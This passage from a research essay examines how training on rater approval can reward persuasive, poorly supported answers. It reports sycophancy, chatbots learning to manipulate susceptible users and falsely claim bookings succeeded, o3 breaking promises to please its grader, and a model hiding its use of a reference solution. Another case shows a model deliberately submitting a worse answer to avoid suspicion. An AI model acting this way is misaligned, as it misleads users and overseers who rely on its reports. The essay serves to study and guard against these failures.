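Experiments that make half the answers wrong are therefore a much easier test for an opponent than criticising a policy that is usually right. Training may also raise h, because an opponent rewarded for winning has the same incentive as the policy it criticises to find persuasive, badly supported arguments. This happened with the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained without word limits. Developers could instead reward an opponent only when experts confirm that the evidence it added changes the verdict, or give it no reward for objecting to a correct answer. Both rules require expert judgments of V for at least some answers.

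## Experiments on models that predict how a rater will react

The largest study of political persuasion used a separate reward model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind. In rater modeling, which has three levels, the policy makes such predictions itself.

- *Learned habits* come from past rewards. If answers that quote a university trial have scored well, the policy quotes university trials more often, whoever is asking.
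- *Inference about the rater* uses clues in the question or conversation. Someone who writes that a supplement has done wonders for their memory will probably like an answer that quotes the favourable trial.
- *Explicit reasoning about grading* happens when the policy works out how a grader will judge an answer before writing it. It might reason that the grader sees only the quotes and so won't notice that four failed trials are missing.

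A habit raises a policy's reward only if it works on most of the raters the policy meets. If the policy can infer what a rater is like, it can also exploit errors that only some raters make. By reasoning explicitly, a policy that knows enough about the grader could exploit errors it was never rewarded for exploiting in training.

### How prediction adds to selection

Best-of-n sampling needs n finished answers and a score for each. A policy that predicts approval can do some of this selection before it writes anything. The model below extends the earlier best-of-n calculation and does not come from any of the studies in this section.

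Suppose the policy considers k possible answers, predicts the approval score of each, and shows only the one with the highest prediction. Here, let r be the correlation between predicted and actual approval. If both are normal, the expected gain in approval, in standard deviations, is:

gain = r × m(k)

As before, m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With r = 0.5 and k = 1,000, the gain is 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62, about the same as ordinary best-of-12 sampling with exact scores. With r = 0.8, it is about the same as best-of-125. The developers see a single answer in each case, so they would record n as 1. (A language model doesn't literally list 1,000 answers and score them. The number k stands for how much of the choice happens before the answer appears.)

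Ordinary selection can then act on the variation in approval that the prediction missed. With r = 0.5, the standard deviation of approval among the answers shown is still about 88% of its original value. If the policy produces 64 such answers, each chosen from its own 1,000 candidates, and a rater picks the best, the total gain in approval is about 3.7 standard deviations. Best-of-n without prediction would need roughly 5,000 samples to achieve the same gain.

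The extra approval may come from better support or from persuasive error. Suppose V and P are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy makes a separate estimate of each. Let t be the correlation between its estimate of V and the real V, and b the same correlation for P. If the policy adds its two best estimates to predict approval, then:

gain in V = t² / sqrt(t² + b²) × m(k)

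gain in P = b² / sqrt(t² + b²) × m(k)

The table shows the gains for k = 1,000 when the policy's accuracy about the truth, t, is 0.5.

| Accuracy about raters' errors (b) | Gain in V | Gain in P | Gain in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.90 | 3.62 |

V rises in every row because raters respond to good support, so a policy that predicts their approval also chooses better-supported answers than it would at random. P rises more than V only if the policy predicts raters' errors more accurately than it predicts the truth. Going down the table, however, approval rises and support falls. If a policy gets better at predicting raters without learning more about the subject, its answers become less well supported.

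Rater modeling also has an honest use that this model omits. A policy that predicts readers will misunderstand a statistical table can explain the table, which corrects a negative P without changing V.

### Answers that match the user's opinion

The simplest clue to a rater's views is an opinion stated in the question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%.

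To see whether raters reward this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features. A statistical model predicted people's choices from the labels with 71.3% accuracy on pairs not used to fit it. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

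In the best-of-n test, Sharma and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then selected among them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As the number of answers to choose from rose from 1 to 32, the selected answers gave in to the user's suggestions less often and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, repeated mistakes instead became more common, as did feedback slanted toward the user's preferences. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

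In another test, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers when given a prompt in which the user asks for truthful ones. Ordinary best-of-n may therefore reduce agreement with users' errors but leave more of it than necessary.

In another test, researchers took 266 common misconceptions, generated 4,096 replies agreeing with the user for each, and kept the reply that a reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored these replies above short, truthful corrections 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. Their errors came from finding the false replies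 convincing rather than from being flattered, since they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

The researchers then used the reward model to choose among all 4,096 replies from the policy they had told to agree. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic. A perfect judge, who always picks a truthful reply if there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%. So the policy had written at least one truthful reply for about three quarters of these misconceptions, but the reward model chose a sycophantic reply in roughly two thirds of those cases. Replies were still more truthful with selection than without it.

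Unlike these answers, WebGPT's had to quote sources. A small test of WebGPT with slanted questions found no clear effect on which side its answers took.

### Singling out susceptible users

Sometimes only a few raters reward a bad answer. Suppose that endorsing a rater's false belief gains one point if the rater is susceptible and loses one point otherwise. If 2% of raters are susceptible, a policy that endorses every rater's false belief loses 0.96 points per answer on average, so training should discourage it. But a policy that recognizes 90% of the susceptible raters, and endorses false beliefs only for raters it identifies as susceptible, will gain points on average as long as it misidentifies fewer than about 1.8% of the others.

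Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such a strategy. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users, called "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urges, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user's background included clues to traits such as gullibility or independence.

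Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to respond appropriately to the others. This still happened when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so the chatbot could pick up on other cues. Training on the 2% did not change the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Averaging could also hide persuasive error. If P rises by 5 points for 2% of raters, the average over all raters rises by only 0.1 points.

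In another setting, a booking assistant used a tool that always failed. Users could not see the tool's output and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the failure, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini filter out training conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In a third setting, a chatbot that gave advice about risky choices learned to leave out their drawbacks. These behaviors are closer to selective quoting than flattery is, because the user loses information that would have changed the rating.

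The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including what the gameable ones would reward. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users, but not how many real people would respond the same way. In the booking and risky-choice settings, every user was gameable, so those results don't show the model singling out gameable users.

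Paid raters should also be harder to target. The policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only errors that are common among raters. Williams and colleagues point out that raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them. Their example is Anthropic's helpfulness data, the source of Sharma and colleagues' 15,000 pairs. In that data, the user was generally also the rater, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs also matched the rater's.

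### Which passages convince a model judge

If the rater is another AI model, the policy may need different quotes to win approval. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web passages supporting each answer. A model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to answer from those alone. A passage's win rate was how often the model gave that passage's answer, counting both orders of the two passages.

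The researchers then edited the passages. Adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the question substantially raised a passage's win rate. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, had little effect or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Similarity between the passage and the question also strongly predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4.

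Such a judge could rate a press release that repeats the words of the supplement question above the report of a large, careful trial. Human raters might prefer the report for its references, though this comparison comes from earlier research on credibility, not from people judging the same passages. The judges also were given no web addresses or publication dates, so they could not use a source's reputation.

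When Wan and colleagues had the judge models rate how convincing a single passage was, the ratings had little relation to which passages they chose. A developer would therefore have to test a judge's choices to find its weaknesses, and a policy learns about those choices through its rewards.

The 2026 comparison of 41 techniques also found that rhetoric mattered little to AI judges. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that evidence for the correct answer made every model tested more confident in that answer, which suggests that these models respond to substance. Current judges probably don't share the exact preferences of judges from 2023.

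### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A policy that quotes only favourable trials may do so regardless of the grader, or because it predicts that the grader will reward such quotes. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing what the policy predicts about the grader and checking whether it then quotes different trials.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe a model acting on these preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate.

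The team could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents include a second party because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users want the same thing, and follow the grader in order to serve users.

The researchers applied the method to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In the test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

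| Version of o3 | Promise broken, if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken, if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behavior, which suggests that it had already been acting as though graders reward completion.

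The same trend appeared with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more, though the size of the increase varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, behavior changed comparatively little over training. In a separate comparison, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

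Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of the three a model was trained to please. The method could still be sensitive to details of the documents, and the two o3 versions are not the ones OpenAI released.

Marks and colleagues (2025) had already used invented documents to teach models what reward models score highly. According to Højmark and colleagues, the models then generalized from these beliefs and acted on them. Both results suggest that a policy can act on a description of its rater. If a policy trained this way reads that raters seldom look for contrary studies, it could therefore start quoting selectively without first being rewarded for it many times. Neither experiment is reported to have tested quoting.

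### Reasoning about graders during training

Some models now reason about graders without any such documents. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this reasoning through part of o3's reinforcement learning. The researchers define *metagaming* as a model considering rewards or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. Metagaming became more common in tests of both capability and alignment. In one scenario, it increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

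In a scenario about falsifying logs, the model came close to predicting how a rater would judge evidence when its output raised the possibility that the scoring "uses LLM to evaluate believability". A policy that maximized approval, regardless of whether the evidence supported the claim, would aim for believability.

Misconduct did not always rise with metagaming. In one test, the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. As training went on, it considered more theories about what would earn a reward, but its rate of misconduct had no significant net change. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the released model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing those thoughts down.

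Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 examines reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The company used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and applied it to coding exercises from training. When the model seemed aware of grading, it usually just passively expected to be graded. In some cases, mainly exercises where an AI grader seemed easy to exploit, the model appeared to be choosing its actions to satisfy that grader. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training. The tool can produce false descriptions, but a second method partly confirmed the pattern. The analysis used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

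Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals associated with graders. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its training reward for behavior also fell, so graders had probably been rewarding these habits. The suppression mainly changed how the model presented its work, not its solutions, although Anthropic did not measure other effects. In an answer with sources, a similar habit would be adding "I have weighed the evidence carefully" without changing the quotes. Such a phrase could raise P, but probably by less than leaving out four trials.

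Individual transcripts show larger changes. In one case from the same system card, a coding model used a reference solution it found in the project's history, then left this out of its report to the user. The task didn't forbid looking at the solution, but the report misled the user about how the model had done the work. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from another Anthropic system card, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model predicted a reader's reaction and changed what it submitted. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such behavior is.

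Whether a model represents its grader as automated or human may also affect its behavior. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, an early result posted online, reports that pushing the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B toward the idea of an automated grader made the model more Machiavellian and more prone to violent actions. Pushing it toward the idea of a human grader had the opposite effect. The researchers are not sure how to interpret this.

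### Why larger policies did not do worse

Larger policies did not overoptimize more in the experiments with simulated raters, even though they may have predicted raters better. One possible explanation is that their accuracy about the truth and about raters' errors grew in the same proportion, which under the screening model would leave the ratio of V to P unchanged. In that model, rater modeling shifts the balance toward P only when accuracy about raters' errors grows faster than accuracy about the truth.

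Those experiments also gave the policies little to predict. Gao and colleagues' policies answered single prompts for a fixed reward model and had no information about a particular rater, so they could mostly only form habits. The studies of grader beliefs and metagaming varied the amount of reinforcement learning by testing the same model at different stages. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behavior emerge in models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, but they did not tune the training equally for all models, so their results don't establish how size matters. The results on policy size therefore give some reason to doubt that capability alone makes the problem worse, but they provide little evidence about a policy that can identify its rater or has learned how graders work.

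None of these studies measured whether rater modeling changes which passages a policy quotes. Researchers could test this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy of a policy would learn that graders look for contrary studies while users prefer a single clear quote, and a second copy would learn the reverse. Both would answer the same disputed questions from the same evidence pool, and experts would count how often each left out important contrary evidence. With about 360 questions per copy, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in omissions from 30% to 40%. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether the effect grows, as it did for broken promises.

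Developers can also make prediction less useful for misleading a rater. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge checks each answer against a source passage that the policy can't see. The policy mostly has to predict what the source supports in order to predict this judge. The judge would also need the passages that the policy left out when an answer quotes evidence.

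## What users reward in deployed search and research assistants

In laboratory studies, researchers choose the raters, the sources and the reward. In commercial products, users ask their own questions, the assistant can search much of the public web, and the developer decides which user reactions count in training. There is good evidence that users reward answers that look well supported. Much less is publicly known about whether developers use votes on answers with sources in training.

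### Votes on answers with citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people asked two unnamed AI models with web search the same question and could vote for the better answer. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the team collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from users in 136 countries. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an answer related to winning, adjusting for the overall strength of the AI model that wrote it.

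| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Claims with a citation that supports them | 0.29 |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 |
| Claims that their citation contradicts | Not significant |

A coefficient of 0.209 means that, between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one extra unit on the study's normalized citation scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

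The last three rows come from about 780 conversations in which a Gemini model read the cited pages and labelled each claim. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, or to pages that supported only a slightly weaker claim, so voters would have had to read closely to notice the mismatch.

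Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers have more room for citations, and voters preferred longer answers, so length may explain part of the citation effect. The researchers also normalized each feature, so the similar coefficients don't prove that voters value one irrelevant citation as much as one supporting citation.

Comparing two versions of Perplexity's Sonar Pro comes close to testing wider retrieval in a real product. The version that took in more search results won 63.9% of its contests on average, compared with 57.6% for the other. On 500 short factual questions, though, they were almost equally accurate (93.2% and 92.6%). Those questions left little room for improvement, so wider reading may have improved answers to open-ended questions. Versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of search context did not differ significantly in approval.

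Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited community platforms and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news. Those are sensible reasons to prefer another source, but a policy trained on such votes could learn to avoid Wikipedia even when it has the best evidence.

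### Whether people check the references

Experiments can separate the effect of references from the effect of length. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. It made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the references did not simply make them careless.

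In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask ChatGPT their own questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant search results or random links taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. A link from someone else's question can look irrelevant from its address alone, which may explain why these participants noticed the difference and Li and Aral's did not.

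Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, which is evidence against users rewarding every additional source. But they checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the web address.

These studies measure a crude persuasive error, in which the source doesn't support the claim at all. The favourable supplement trial would count as a relevant, supporting citation in all of them. If few users look at a source's address, even fewer will search for four trials that the answer doesn't mention.

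### Audits of citations since 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 people judge how four early generative search engines answered 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The annotators rated how useful each answer seemed before they checked its citations.

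| Product, early 2023 | Accurate citations | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.96. With only four products, unrelated figures would give a correlation at least that strong about 4% of the time, so it is suggestive at best. Liu and colleagues attribute it to products copying text from their sources, which makes citations accurate but can leave the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate, well-cited statements about biological evolution, which didn't help. The correlation could therefore arise without annotators being fooled, but developers who chose among these four products by perceived usefulness alone would have picked the one with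 the least accurate citations.

Later audits cover *deep research* modes, in which the assistant searches repeatedly and writes a long report. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research configurations in August 2025. An AI judge decided whether each source supported each statement. The table gives results for the deep research modes, including Copilot's "Think Deeper".

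| Product | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements with no support | Accurate citations | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |

The number of sources was almost unrelated to the share of unsupported statements (the correlation is −0.18, though across only five products).

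I would not rely on the exact figures. On 100 checks, the judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts. GPT-5 was the default model for the audit's automated steps, so a preference for its own style may have helped the GPT-5 product. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its answers had about six citations each, of which three or four were accurate, yet almost none of its roughly seven relevant statements had support. For both to be true, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a far higher figure for Perplexity's citation accuracy, about 94.3%, from another source.

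Of these measures, the last column is the closest to selective quoting. It covers 168 debate questions, and an answer counted as one-sided unless it included at least one statement on each side. Many of the questions leaned one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" In one example, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. This resembles the agreement with users' views in earlier experiments, but an assistant that takes a "why" question literally would do the same without any training on approval.

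Other audits look for more basic faults. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used software to test links from answers to 100 research queries. They counted a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive had no copy of the page. By that measure, 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent and 13.3% of those from Gemini's were invented. (Some may be real pages that the archive missed.)

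*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three research agents, not consumer products, on unsolved biomedical questions. One AI judge rated 15.9% of 4,649 citations to papers that exist as not supporting the claim they were cited for, and another rated 10.6% that way. The first judge rated only 37.4% as fully supporting the claim and most of the rest as partially supporting it.

Invented links are the easiest of these faults to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check links while answering, each model's share of broken links fell below 1%.

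### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest public case of user approval misleading a developer involves flattery rather than quotes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

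OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' saved memories may also have contributed to the sycophancy in some cases.

Even a useful signal such as user votes can favor agreeable answers over candid ones if it has enough weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user votes, while an agreeable answer scores 6 and 9. If votes have a weight of 20%, the candid answer wins, 7.4 to 6.6. At 50%, the agreeable one wins, 7.5 to 6.5. The agreeable answer wins whenever votes have more than a third of the total weight.

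OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, but its automated evaluations did not track sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group given the new model with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

This looks more like persuasive error (P) than reward-model error (E), because real users' reactions agreed with the reward, but neither reliably indicated whether the answers were good for the users. But OpenAI published no figures, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed.

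A policy could also target ChatGPT's users more easily than WebGPT's contractors, since the person who votes has just been chatting with the model.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce an optional early-testing phase and let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B results are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with advice that turns out badly, but it would help less with the supplement question, because a user who never hears of the failed trials may stay satisfied for years.

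### What is public about sources, samples and votes

OpenAI confirmed in both statements that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help train ChatGPT. In the longer statement, it did not disclose how much weight the ratings have, whether ratings of answers with web sources count differently, how many responses the model writes to each prompt during training, or whether ChatGPT drafts several answers and shows the best one. By contrast, the WebGPT and GopherCite papers reported the exact number of samples.

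Reward models are a second possible route. Miroyan and colleagues released their votes publicly and suggest training reward models on them, potentially combined with objective measures such as whether citations support the claims they are attached to. Without those measures, such a model would probably learn to reward irrelevant citations too.

Reported source counts vary widely. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models*, a third-party paper, reports that Gemini Deep Research browses more than 100 pages per query and that ChatGPT's version cites between 20 and more than 60 sources. Rao and colleagues counted 113 links per query for Gemini and 41 for OpenAI, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted 33 and 18 on a different set of questions. These counts are lower limits on the size of the evidence pool, because a search can return many pages that the assistant never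 opens or cites. They are still large enough for the pool-size problem to arise on a disputed question.

### Why an outside audit cannot identify the cause

Suppose four assistants answer "yes" to the supplement question, each with one citation.

| What happened | Link works | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant invented a trial | No | No |
| It cited a real trial of a different supplement | Yes | No |
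| Its search missed the four failed trials | Yes | Yes |
| It read the failed trials and left them out | Yes | Yes |

An audit that checks links catches only the invented trial, while one that checks whether sources support the claims also catches the wrong supplement. The last two assistants would pass both audits, so the results wouldn't distinguish between them.

A failed audit also leaves the cause unclear. An unsupported claim may come from a poor search, from a citation attached to the wrong sentence, or from training that rewarded irrelevant citations because users liked them. High error rates in deployed products are therefore weak evidence of selection for persuasiveness, and low error rates would not rule it out.

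Access to the intermediate steps helps locate errors. Many research assistants pass information through several AI agents, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares each agent's output with its input. In two systems built on stronger models, the main fault shifted from invented content in the agents that gathered material to wrong citations in the agent that coordinated the report. A system built on a smaller model invented content at every stage. Changes guided by this diagnosis raised the share of supported claims by 5 percentage points.

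Such a trace could show that an assistant had read the failed trials before leaving them out. Outsiders don't have one for most products, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that it's often impossible to audit afterwards how research agents selected their evidence. It proposes linking every key claim to its evidence in a way that keeps contradictions visible.

Even a full trace would not show why the assistant left the trials out. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same policy before and after training on votes, or compare the selected answers with the rejected ones.

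The Search Arena data include users' votes and the web addresses each model retrieved, so researchers could use them to test whether users prefer one-sided answers. Experts could review answers to disputed questions and mark those that left out important contrary evidence the model had retrieved. Researchers could then count how often users voted for the one-sided answer in pairs where only one answer left out such evidence. Detecting a 55% preference for the one-sided answer, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take nearly 800 such pairs without ties.
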